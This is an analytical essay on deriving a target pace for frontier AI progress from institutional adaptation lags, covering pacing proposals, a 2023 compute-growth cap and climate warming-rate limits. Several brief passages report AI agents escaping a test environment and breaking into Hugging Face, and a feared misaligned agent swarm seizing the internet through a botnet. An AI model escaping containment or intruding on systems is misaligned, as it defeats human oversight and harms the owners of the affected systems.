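# Converting institutional lags into a target rate of AI capability growth

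## From a time lag to a rate of progress

In the debate over artificial intelligence, pacing means deliberately choosing how fast the most capable AI systems (the "frontier") improve. It differs from a pause, which would set the rate to zero. A pacing rule needs a target rate, which might be derived from a common argument for slower progress. Legislatures, regulators, courts and security teams take months to decades to adjust to a new technology. Proponents argue that if AI improves faster than these institutions can adjust, harms will accumulate before anyone can handle them, so AI should improve no faster than the institutions can follow.

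Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same observation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Over four years, he notes, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) says that legislation becomes difficult once passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models.

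These comparisons are between durations, but a target rate is measured in units of capability per year. Knowing that a legislature needs two years to pass a statute is therefore not enough to calculate a target rate, because the calculation also requires an amount of capability.

### The simplest model

Suppose that AI capability has a score on some index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, is an example. Suppose also that an institution has a place on the same scale, namely the level of AI that its rules, staff and habits can already cope with. The distance between the two is the gap, g. Call the institution's adaptation lag τ: the time it takes to adjust to a given change. The simplest assumption is that the institution closes the gap at a speed of g/τ, so that it moves faster the further it has fallen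 behind. If capability grows by a steady r points a year, the gap changes according to

dg/dt = r − g/τ

While the gap is small, capability pulls away faster than the institution catches up. As the gap widens the institution speeds up, until the two rates match. That happens at g = rτ, and there the gap stays, with the institution able to cope with AI as it stood τ years earlier. (An institution that reacted to each advance after a fixed delay of τ years would trail by the same distance, so the result does not hang on the exact manner of catching up.) Now let G be the tolerable gap, the furthest the institution may trail before the harm becomes unacceptable. The fastest steady rate that keeps it within that distance is

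r = G/τ

If an institution lags by 5 years and the tolerable gap is 15 points, the target rate is 3 points a year. If capability grew by 15 points a year instead, the institution would be 75 points behind.

The formula gives the gap's eventual size, which takes time to reach. An institution that starts level with the technology and then faces growth of 15 points a year falls 15 points behind after about thirteen months. By this standard, a shorter burst of growth would do no lasting damage. But if the institution already trails by 30 points, holding growth to 3 points a year still leaves it about 20 points behind five years later. This backlog of unabsorbed change is an adaptation deficit, and a target rate calculated from G and τ alone does not account for it.

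Acceleration is a bigger problem. If the yearly gain, r, itself rises by one point every year, the gap keeps growing, and with a five-year lag it eventually widens by five points a year. This matters because much of the current worry is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which could make r rise on its own.

### What the historical record leaves out

A historian can estimate τ from records of when a technology arrived and when the statute, the inspectorate or the insurance market caught up with it. Records cannot supply G in the same way, because G is a judgement about how much harm people should put up with in the meantime.

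Estimating G from the gaps that societies lived with in the past has two problems. First, people live with many things they would not have chosen, so those gaps were not necessarily acceptable to them. Second, the calculation is circular. In the model, the gap that past growth produced equals the past rate times τ. Using that gap as G and dividing by τ gives the past rate again, whatever the value of τ, so the lags have no effect on the result.

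The record also contains little about throughput, which is how much change an institution can process in a year. Two agencies might each need two years to write a rule, but one has the staff to work on ten rules at once and the other on only one. Their lags are identical, yet the first finishes five rules a year and the second finishes one every two years. The simple model leaves out this difference because in it an institution that is twice as far behind works twice as fast, without limit. If the institution in the example has a ceiling of 2 points a year, it reaches that ceiling when the gap is 10 points. At the supposedly safe rate of 3 points a year, the gap then grows by a point every year, passes 15 after another five years and continues to grow. The target rate therefore can't exceed the smaller of G/τ and the throughput.

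In software projects, AI tools already produce code faster than people can review it. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when one part of a pipeline becomes much faster, its owners need to limit the input. His example is the open-source project Pi, whose maintainers automatically close proposed changes from anyone they don't trust. The reviewers may still read each change as quickly as before, but more changes arrive.

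The same could happen with the models themselves. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the commentator Samuel Hammond, who points out that human frictions used to create automatic buffers between releases, during which researchers could probe a new model and others could harden their systems. Hammond's straight-line projection of release dates has a new frontier model appearing roughly every day by January 2027. Such a projection is a weak basis for a date, and Hammond questions whether a daily cadence makes sense. But even a far milder speed-up would matter. One team that needs six weeks per evaluation can comfortably handle two models a year but could not keep up with two a month.

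### Choices that the lag does not settle

Converting lags into a rate requires deciding whose lags count. The slowest institution may not set the limit, because institutions also differ in how far they can safely trail AI capability. Suppose courts take ten years to adjust but can trail by 60 points without disaster, while network defenders take one year but can trail by only 4 points. Dividing each tolerable gap by the corresponding lag gives a maximum rate of 6 points a year for the courts and 4 for the defenders. The defenders are the binding constraint, meaning the institution whose limit is reached first as the pace rises, even though they adapt ten times as fast.

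The allowable rate also depends on whether institutions adjust at the same time or one after another, which cannot be determined from the lengths of their lags. Suppose a legislature needs one year, a standards body two and an inspectorate five. If all three can start at once, only the longest lag matters, and a tolerable gap of 15 points again allows 3 points a year. If each must wait for the one before (a serial chain), the lags add up to eight years and the rate drops to about 1.9 points a year.

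The unit of capability is also a choice. A lag in years can be combined equally well with index points, computing power or the length of task a model can complete, and rates in these units do not convert neatly into one another. The same problem affects G, because a gap of 15 points is a meaningful tolerance only if each point requires about as much adjustment at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

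A single rate may also be too coarse. Hammond describes recent progress as "spikey", with mathematics and hacking far ahead of other fields. If other capabilities stayed the same, a cap on one overall score would allow a large jump in cyber capability and so fail to help the people defending networks. Separate rates for separate fields would avoid this, but developers would need to be able to hold back one skill while improving others.

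Last, past lags may not hold. Institutions under pressure sometimes move faster than they have before, and AI could speed up some of their adaptation. Lags could also grow, since most recorded ones come from institutions that were adapting to one new technology at a time. The lag may even depend on the rate of progress. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study how to regulate a technology when private actors learn about it in two ways, by scaling it up and by letting time pass. They do not study institutional delay, but the same distinction applies to it. To the extent that regulators and defenders learn from seeing new systems in use, slower progress gives them less to learn from each year, and τ could lengthen as r falls. Dividing G by a fixed τ would then overstate how much safety the slowdown provides. If they mostly need time to think, draft and hire,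 a fixed τ is a fair approximation.

### Calls for pacing without a rate

Until 2026, this was largely a theoretical exercise. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that capability development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories' comments come close to the lag argument. Stephanie Chan, for example, wrote that AI may progress far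 more quickly than societies and states can adapt.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in similar terms after his company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing may be necessary to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Altman is appealing to an adaptation lag, but he doesn't say how long it is, and the institution that has to adapt is all of society.

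*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) comes closer to giving a number. It calls for building AI at a "balanced rate" and proposes three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries (including limits on the rate of unchecked progress), and then global coordination. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended).

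Converting a delay of an extra year or two into a rate requires a guess at how far away the critical level is. Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet. He does not equate that with the critical level, but if it were, adding one year to 12 months would halve the average rate of progress, and adding two years to 6 months would cut it to a fifth.

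Other proposals also leave the rate open. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Setting a date for a level fixes the average rate up to that date, but not the path. Developers could make no progress for two years and then make all of it in the final month, too fast for any institution with a long lag to follow. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately and to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably surpassed the race for capability. Applying that test would require a common measure of progress in safety and capability.

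The advocates disagree about whether the target rate is below the present one. Dean Ball signed the July letter, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown relative to the explosive growth that automated AI research might bring, to a rate still much faster than today's. Amodei writes that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Leicht considers AI already too fast for today's institutions. In the formula, they disagree about whether G/τ is above or below the current r, and none of them has published a value for G.

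Polling indicates that Americans want AI progress to slow, but not by how much. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which 67% of Americans say that AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He thinks the Congress elected in November 2026 is more likely to take major action on AI, though a presidential veto could block strong legislation. Leicht expects American policymakers to attempt pacing soon, and fears that without a worked-out method they will shut down a lab or two, or ban the deployment of new models.

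Leicht distinguishes three kinds of rule that they could prepare instead. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into AI development. Safety gates block further development until the developer meets a safety standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He would combine all three in sequence.

Of these, only a speed limit uses r directly. Under a safety gate, the pace depends on how long developers need to pass, and it could be far above or far below what institutions can absorb. A plain waiting period fixes the time between steps but not their size. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days before a new model may help to improve the next, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also that they are fairly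 easy to game. To set an input limit from a lag, a regulator would need G, τ and an estimate of how much capability each additional unit of computing power adds.

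## The 2023 proposal to cap training compute growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

Three years before the open letter, Cleo Nardo proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) that humanity limit the growth of AI training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Nardo offered this limit as the pace that society can absorb, and modelled it on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, a single figure that people could support while disagreeing about how to reach it.

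### The argument and its lags

A few days later Nardo published an argument for the target in five steps:

1. The economy can adapt to new technology only up to some maximum rate.
2. Going faster generally brings no social or economic benefit.
3. Going faster brings serious risks and costs.
4. AI is already going faster.
5. AI progress should therefore slow down.

Nardo's argument starts from the fact that economies adjust slowly, because prices are sticky, employees have contracts, and investors take time to move their money. Suppose OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and then stopped. Workers would have got more done, companies would have cut prices to compete, and some new industries would have become viable. After a few years the economy would have settled into a new equilibrium with cheaper goods and more leisure. Nardo then argues that a better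 model adds nothing until the economy has finished adjusting, because the bottleneck is how fast firms and workers can reorganize.

To estimate how long society takes to adapt, Nardo lists five durations. Students spend 3 to 6 years at university. Employees change jobs every 5 to 10 years, and politicians come up for re-election on a similar timescale. Companies can survive for 5 to 10 years in an economy that no longer suits them, and big government projects take 2 to 10 years. Nardo concludes from this "rough intuition" that society needs 5 to 10 years to adapt to a shock the size of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed about three months later, in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Nardo argues that OpenAI could have held it back until some time between 2028 and 2033 without leaving the world worse off.

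The listed durations are cycle lengths, and nobody measured how long an adjustment took. This matters because different people's cycles overlap. In replies to readers, Nardo guessed that GPT-3.5 would eventually lead to a reallocation of perhaps 10% of labour, including knock-on effects. But if employees change jobs every 5 to 10 years, then 10 to 20% of them change jobs each year, so ordinary turnover could in principle move 10% of the workforce within 6 to 12 months. The real adjustment would take longer, by an amount that can't be worked out from job length alone, because most people who change jobs don't move to where AI has created demand, and some would have to retrain first.

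### What the cap would have allowed

The target sets a maximum size for any training run in year Y:

log₁₀(maximum FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022 and grows by 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). It doubles every 18 months and rises a hundredfold each decade. Nardo put the actual growth of training runs at 0.5 OOM a year, or about 3.2-fold. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* later put it at about fourfold, twice the peak growth rate of mobile phone adoption. Even the capped rate would have been slightly faster than the 1.5-fold yearly growth of solar power capacity between 2001 and 2010.

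GPT-4 took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, the limit would have been about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming it rises continuously through the year, so GPT-4 was about 16 times too large. At 0.2 OOM a year, the limit would reach GPT-4's size in late March 2029, as Nardo calculated. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of trends in training compute, estimates that frontier models pretrained in 2024 used possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap would not permit a run of that size until 2034. The analysis also projected that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene could handle runs of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, which the cap would not permit until 2040.

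These dates depend heavily on the starting level. If the limit had begun at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, each would come five years earlier, and GPT-4 would have been one year late instead of six. Nardo chose a start date in the past because a limit that starts from the day of the negotiations rewards whoever drags them out.

In the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, one reader objected that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo answered that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it exempted the states that already had weapons. The reader replied that those states could threaten anyone who broke the rules, which OpenAI could not. The objection concerns whether anyone would adopt the cap and doesn't address whether 0.2 is the right rate.

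### Deriving a rate from the lags

The formula does not use the 5 to 10 years. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, suggested the figure of 0.2 to Nardo in correspondence, which prompted the proposal. Nardo explicitly offers no particular justification for the number, so that people with different reasons can support it.

The post mentions two facts that make 0.2 look less arbitrary. It was the growth rate of machine-learning training runs before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. It is also slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip roughly every two years, which comes to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. A commenter explained that if the cap rose more slowly than chips improved, unused computing power would accumulate, and anyone who broke the rule could leap far ahead. But neither fact is about how fast society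 adapts. Choosing 0.2 because it was the growth rate before 2012 would be as circular as treating past gaps as tolerable gaps.

One can still derive a rate from Nardo's lags. If developers should wait for society to adapt to one model before introducing the next, the tolerable gap is one generation of models. The target rate is then the increase in training compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, divided by 5 to 10 years.

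OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5, so the size of the step has to be assumed. Nardo puts the largest training runs of 2022 at about 10²⁴ FLOP. If GPT-3.5 was that large, GPT-4 took 28 times as much compute, a step of 1.45 OOM. Spread over 5 to 10 years, this gives 0.14 to 0.29 OOM a year. Sevilla's 0.2 falls within that range and corresponds to an adaptation time of about seven years. The number and the lags are therefore compatible, but other assumptions that are just as defensible give different answers:

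| Assumption | Compute step (OOM) | Adaptation time (years) | Target rate (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 used 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.45 | 5–10 | 0.14–0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 used a tenth of GPT-4's compute | 1 | 5–10 | 0.10–0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 used a hundredth of GPT-4's compute | 2 | 5–10 | 0.20–0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 used 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 is a smaller shock | 1.45 | 2–4 | 0.36–0.72 |

The last row follows from Nardo's guess, in the same reply to readers, that GPT-4 would reallocate about 4% of labour on top of the 10% from GPT-3.5. If society needs 5 to 10 years to move 10% of labour, it should need 2 to 4 years to move 4%. After absorbing GPT-3.5, it could absorb a step as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 every 2 to 4 years. Training compute could therefore grow by 0.36 to 0.72 OOM a year, a range that includes the 0.5 that Nardo wanted to slow down.

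Nardo's labour figures are guesses, and a single pair of models can't establish how disruption scales with compute. But the result shows how much the derivation depends on the assumption that every order of magnitude is an equally large shock. The same lags allow faster growth in compute if later orders of magnitude disrupt less, but the cap should be below 0.2 if they disrupt more, for instance because models become able to do whole jobs.

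### Algorithmic progress under a compute cap

Developers also improve models by finding better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with less computation. Researchers use effective compute to put both kinds of progress on one scale. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains that a gain in effective compute is the increase in scale that would have produced the same improvement without any innovation.

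A commonly used estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, or by 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM). Adding the 0.2 OOM of raw compute growth allowed by the cap gives effective compute growth of about 0.68 OOM a year, or nearly fivefold. Developers could then have matched GPT-4 within the cap around the end of 2024, more than four years before the date in Nardo's post. The estimate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, but even if efficiency only doubled each year, effective compute would grow by 0.5 OOM a year, as fast as raw compute was growing when Nardo wrote.

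Nardo anticipated that developers could use better algorithms to get around a cap on training compute. The target does not specify how to measure the growth of training runs, but the post suggests a measure that would prevent such workarounds, called the effective training footprint. It includes the compute used for any earlier model on which the new one builds. If a major algorithmic innovation divides the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of models trained with it is multiplied by that factor.

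Applying the 0.2 OOM cap to raw compute and algorithmic efficiency combined would, however, be far stricter than the table of yearly limits suggests. If efficiency improves by 0.48 OOM a year, raw compute has to shrink by 0.28 OOM a year to keep total growth at 0.2. The largest permitted training run would shrink by almost half each year, to about a twenty-fifth of its original size after five years. Nardo's figure of 0.5 OOM a year for existing growth counts only raw compute. With algorithmic progress included, the trend was close to 1 OOM a year, so the target would have cut growth to about a fifth of its former rate instead of two fifths.

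Enforcement would also become harder. An inspector can estimate the FLOP in a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but would have to compare the resulting models to find out how efficient the algorithms were. One commenter suggested capping the yearly gain on a basket of benchmarks instead. Another participant proposed keeping the limit on compute and using such a basket to adjust it, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The first commenter then pointed out that developers would have an incentive to move into fields the basket doesn't cover.

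A cap on the size of individual training runs also doesn't limit how much compute developers use for research, which would need a separate rule. This matters most if AI takes over the research. Redwood Research's post gives a median guess of 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research and development at a company that goes as fast as it can, equal to 30 years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software improvements alone could add about 12 OOMs, or 60 years of growth at that rate. Both figures are speculative, but the signatories of the 2026 letter worry about automated research, and a limit on raw training compute would do little to slow the software improvements it produces.

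### Skipped versions and immediate benefits

Nardo's readers mostly attacked the second step of the argument, that progress beyond the adaptive limit brings no benefit. One pointed out that GPT-4 came only months after GPT-3.5, so the effects of both would unfold over the same years. Adapting to both need not take longer than adapting to GPT-3.5 alone, and nobody would have wasted money on procedures built around the weaker model. Another reader compared this with developing countries that skipped landlines. Similarly, a company that adopts language models in 2024 doesn't start with GPT-2 and then move through each later model.

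Whether this defeats Nardo's claim depends on what kind of limit the adaptive limit is. If it is a plain delay of seven years, society always makes full use of the AI of seven years ago, so doubling the speed of progress eventually doubles the speed at which benefits arrive. It also doubles the gap between society and the frontier, so the risks may still justify a slowdown, but the slowdown would sacrifice some benefits. If the limit is instead on how much progress society can absorb each year, extra progress goes unused until society catches up, and Nardo is right that speeding it up achieves nothing in the meantime.

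Nardo replied that a complex system can handle a disturbance slow enough for its internal processes to keep up, just as a tap on the head is harmless but an anvil is not. Nardo used the estimate that the two models would reallocate 10% and 4% of labour to support this argument about throughput. A firm that skips GPT-3.5 avoids one round of reorganisation, but the workers whose jobs disappear still have to find new ones, and it is better for them to do so over 5 to 10 years than over three months. This answer is reasonable, but it is an argument about the costs of rapid change (the third step), and its strength depends on how much displaced workers gain from a slower transition.

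A different reader thought it obvious that better models help people at once. This reader predicted that if OpenAI released a much stronger model tomorrow, programmers would describe a feature and the model would write it, and many people's daily lives would change within a month. Another participant answered that this was true of the kind of people who post on AI forums, but that the average American would notice little for years.

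Evidence since then mostly favours the second view, though it also shows how quickly habits can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. In that case a change to the product removed most of the lag without users having to learn anything.

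Companies also seem to trail the frontier. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of the AI company Savvi AI, as saying that most enterprise customers aren't using state-of-the-art models. This is one vendor's impression, without figures. A column in The National cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function, but the use of AI agents remained in single digits in almost every function. The column also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that found generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. An earlier study put the share at 0.5 to 3.5% in August 2024. If the two figures are comparable, use is still shallow but grew by more than half in a year.

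This supports Nardo to the extent that most firms would lose little if the next model came later, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmless. According to PYMNTS, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' enterprise revenue, and those heavy users may well benefit from new models as soon as they appear.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on speed limits

Slow adoption can also be an argument against a cap. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree with Nardo that society absorbs new technology slowly, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. But they conclude that slow adoption already protects society from sudden change, and that drastic interventions could make things worse.

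They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms change around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and safety is a common one. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Invention also depends on adoption, because developers need experience from real use to make their systems reliable. This is partly why self-driving cars took two decades.

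In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, policymakers need not worry as much about how fast developers improve it. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the barriers lie outside the technology. In the simple model, their argument implies that r, the rate institutions have to keep up with, is the rate at which new capabilities come into use, so a cap on training compute would slow the wrong process.

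Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences in many places instead of restricting a few developers. In a May 2026 essay in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a government intervention as extraordinary if it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal political process. Nardo's cap would meet at least the first two criteria. They are more open to voluntary evaluations before a model's release, which could give defenders more time to prepare. Such evaluations are also a form of delay, but they delay deployment rather than training.

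Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for the labour market, where whole organisations have to change. It is weaker for misuse because, as they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects deepfakes, told PYMNTS that new capabilities are used in attacks on bank contact centres roughly three to six months after their release, while defenders can move only as fast as procurement allows. Colman sells such defences, but if he is roughly right, the slow adoption that protects workers from AI also leaves banks exposed to attack.

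In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra makes the related point that the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, determine when AI will have replaced the last job but have no influence on where the first dangerous use occurs. She is most concerned that AI companies will apply their systems almost exclusively to their own research, so that the outside world notices little until very capable systems emerge within a few years.

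Narayanan expects the effects outside the companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them, but he agreed that two observations Cotra proposed would be strong evidence against his view. One would be AI companies letting their systems act as team leads, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. The other would be an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra also asked what he would do if a trial found that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the materials, but could see some version of a pause being warranted if the evidence was compelling and openly available models were not as capable.

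## Warming limits derived from how fast ecosystems adapt

Nardo modelled the compute cap on the 2°C climate target, which limits how much the planet may warm but not how fast. In the 1990s, climate scientists also proposed limits on the speed of warming, which they derived from how fast ecosystems and economies can adjust.

The legal starting point was Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which governments adopted in 1992. According to the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, "within a time-frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change". The time-frame must also protect food production and allow sustainable economic development. The word "naturally" appears to rule out plans that rely on foresters replanting species farther north.

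The article gives no number. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues point out that even if scientists knew exactly how ecosystems respond to warming, someone would still have to decide what counts as natural adaptation.

### The limit of 0.1°C per decade

Before the convention existed, *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990) proposed the first influential limit, that the planet warm by no more than 0.1°C per decade. The report came from the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a forerunner of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). At a workshop in Rotterdam in April 1990, participants agreed on the limits and wrote the executive summary. They acknowledged that estimates at the time came from simple extrapolations of a system full of surprises, and wanted periodic reviews of the targets.

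In *The safe landing approach* (1998), Swart, Berk and colleagues later described 0.1°C as a proposal from an ecological, risk-averse perspective. They had little direct evidence of how fast ecosystems can adapt, so they turned to the end of the last ice age, when the climate changed rapidly. Vegetation then matched the climate only on timescales of more than several centuries. This shows that plants can lag far behind rapid warming, but deriving 0.1°C or any other rate from it also requires a judgement about how much lag is acceptable.

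### The limit of 0.2°C per decade

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of natural and social scientists that advises the German government, proposed a limit twice as high in its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien*. The council first decided how much harm people and nature could bear, then worked out which changes in climate would stay within those bounds, and finally how much carbon dioxide the world could emit. The permitted range of climates is the "tolerable window" that gives the approach its name.

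One side of the window is a maximum global average temperature. The warmest period between the last two ice ages averaged 16.1°C. WBGU added half a degree to be generous, which set the maximum at 16.6°C, 2°C above the pre-industrial average of 14.6°C.

The other side is the limit on speed, which WBGU derived mainly from costs:

1. Economists believed that climate costs of 3 to 5% of world output, year after year for decades, would seriously disrupt society. WBGU accepted 5% as just bearable. West Germany's yearly transfers to East Germany were then about 5% of German output.
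2. Most studies estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost 1 to 2% of world output. In WBGU's climate models, such a doubling meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade.
3. The studies left out droughts, floods and storms, as well as interactions with other problems such as soil degradation. WBGU judged that with these included, warming of 0.2°C per decade could well cost the full 5%.

The third step more than doubles the cost without a calculation, and WBGU described the link between speed and cost as an educated guess. Its own cost function shows how much depends on that guess. For temperatures well below the ceiling, WBGU assumed that costs rise with the square of the speed:

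S = 5% × (v / 0.2)²

Here v is the warming rate in °C per decade and S is the yearly cost as a share of world output. If warming of 0.2°C per decade cost only 2%, a budget of 5% would allow 0.32°C per decade. If it cost 5%, as WBGU assumed, but people would bear only 3%, the limit would fall to 0.15°C per decade. Both sets of assumptions are about as defensible as WBGU's, yet the limits they give differ by a factor of about two.

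WBGU also offered an ecological justification that didn't depend on the economics. It cited a German parliamentary commission for the view that ecosystems would probably struggle with warming of more than 0.1°C per decade. It then assumed that natural systems were twice as resilient as people usually supposed, which again gave 0.2°C. The doubling fits WBGU's general approach of setting generous limits to avoid being too pessimistic about what climate policy would have to achieve. But it means that the 0.1°C and 0.2°C limits were based on much the same ecological evidence.

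The temperature ceiling rests on the record of past climates, but the speed limit does not. The IPCC's later *Working Group III* account of the method mistakenly bases both limits on such "geohistorical arguments".

WBGU's window has one more feature. Because adaptation should become harder as the planet nears the ceiling, the permitted speed shrinks over the last degree. If d is the remaining distance to the ceiling in °C, the limit there is

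v = 0.2 × √d

The permitted rate of warming is 0.14°C per decade at half a degree below the ceiling and zero at the ceiling. The window's limits on rate and temperature are therefore consistent with each other. A fixed rate limit would allow warming to continue at the maximum rate until it reached the ceiling, where it would have to stop at once.

### How much vegetation keeps up

Swart and colleagues used IMAGE 2.1, a computer model that divides the world's land into a grid, to study how such rates would affect vegetation. For each cell, the model calculates which type of vegetation the local climate and soil would support. When the climate changes, a different type may suit the cell better, but its seeds first have to arrive, and the young plants have to take root and mature. This lag is negligible for deserts, less than 20 years for grass and shrubs, and much more than 20 years for forests.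 Until the new type arrives, the cell holds vegetation that no longer fits the climate and will probably degrade.

Without climate policy, 40 to 50% of the world's vegetation would shift to another type by 2100. If governments stabilised the concentration of carbon dioxide, 15 to 30% would shift, depending on the level.

Leemans and Eickhout (2004), in *Another reason for concern*, found that warming of 1 to 2°C would affect most species and ecosystems and limit their capacity to adapt. They estimated that at 0.1°C per decade for a century, about 10% of the world's ecosystems would have to change type, and about half of these would adapt in time. At 0.3°C per decade, 22% would have to change, and only about 30% of these would adapt in time. Forests did worse, with the share that adapts falling from 36% at the slower rate to 17% at the faster one.

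The share of all ecosystems that fail to adapt rises from about 5% at the slower rate, 0.1°C per decade, to about 15% at the faster one. Setting the limit at 0.1°C per decade therefore means accepting the loss of about one ecosystem in twenty. Part of the difference between the two rates comes from the total amount of warming rather than its speed, because each rate runs for a hundred years and the faster one leaves the world 2°C hotter than the slower one does.

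### How fast trees can move

The lag for forests depends on how quickly trees can spread, which ecologists long estimated from fossil pollen. Lake mud preserves pollen in layers, so researchers can date when a tree such as beech became common nearby. They divide the distance from the tree's ice-age refuge by the time it took to arrive. The resulting speeds commonly ranged from 100 to 1,000 metres a year.

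The distance is the uncertain part, because a few scattered trees shed too little pollen to stand out in the mud, so a small northern refuge is easy to miss. For example, pollen might suggest that a species spread 1,500 km in 5,000 years, or 300 metres a year. If it started from a refuge 400 km away, it spread 80 metres a year.

McLachlan, Clark and Manos (2005), in *Molecular Indicators of Tree Migration Capacity under Rapid Climate Change*, looked for evidence of such refuges in the DNA of living American beeches and red maples. They mapped variants of chloroplast DNA, which these trees inherit through the seed, so their distribution holds traces of where seeds once travelled. The map suggested that both species had survived the ice age in sparse populations, perhaps within 500 km of the ice sheet. If so, the trees spread by less than 100 metres a year, which fits better with what ecologists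 know about how far seeds travel and how long trees take to mature.

To see whether that is fast enough, one needs the speed at which the climate itself moves. Loarie and colleagues (2009), in *The Velocity of Climate Change*, divided the rate of warming at each place by how steeply temperature changes across the surrounding landscape:

°C per year ÷ °C per km = km per year

The velocity of climate change is how fast a species must move to stay at the same temperature. On a mountainside a short move uphill is enough, while on a plain the nearest cooler place may be far away. In a mid-range emissions scenario, the global average was 420 metres a year. The figure was only 80 metres a year in tropical and subtropical conifer forests, which mostly grow in mountains, but about 1,260 metres a year in flooded grasslands.

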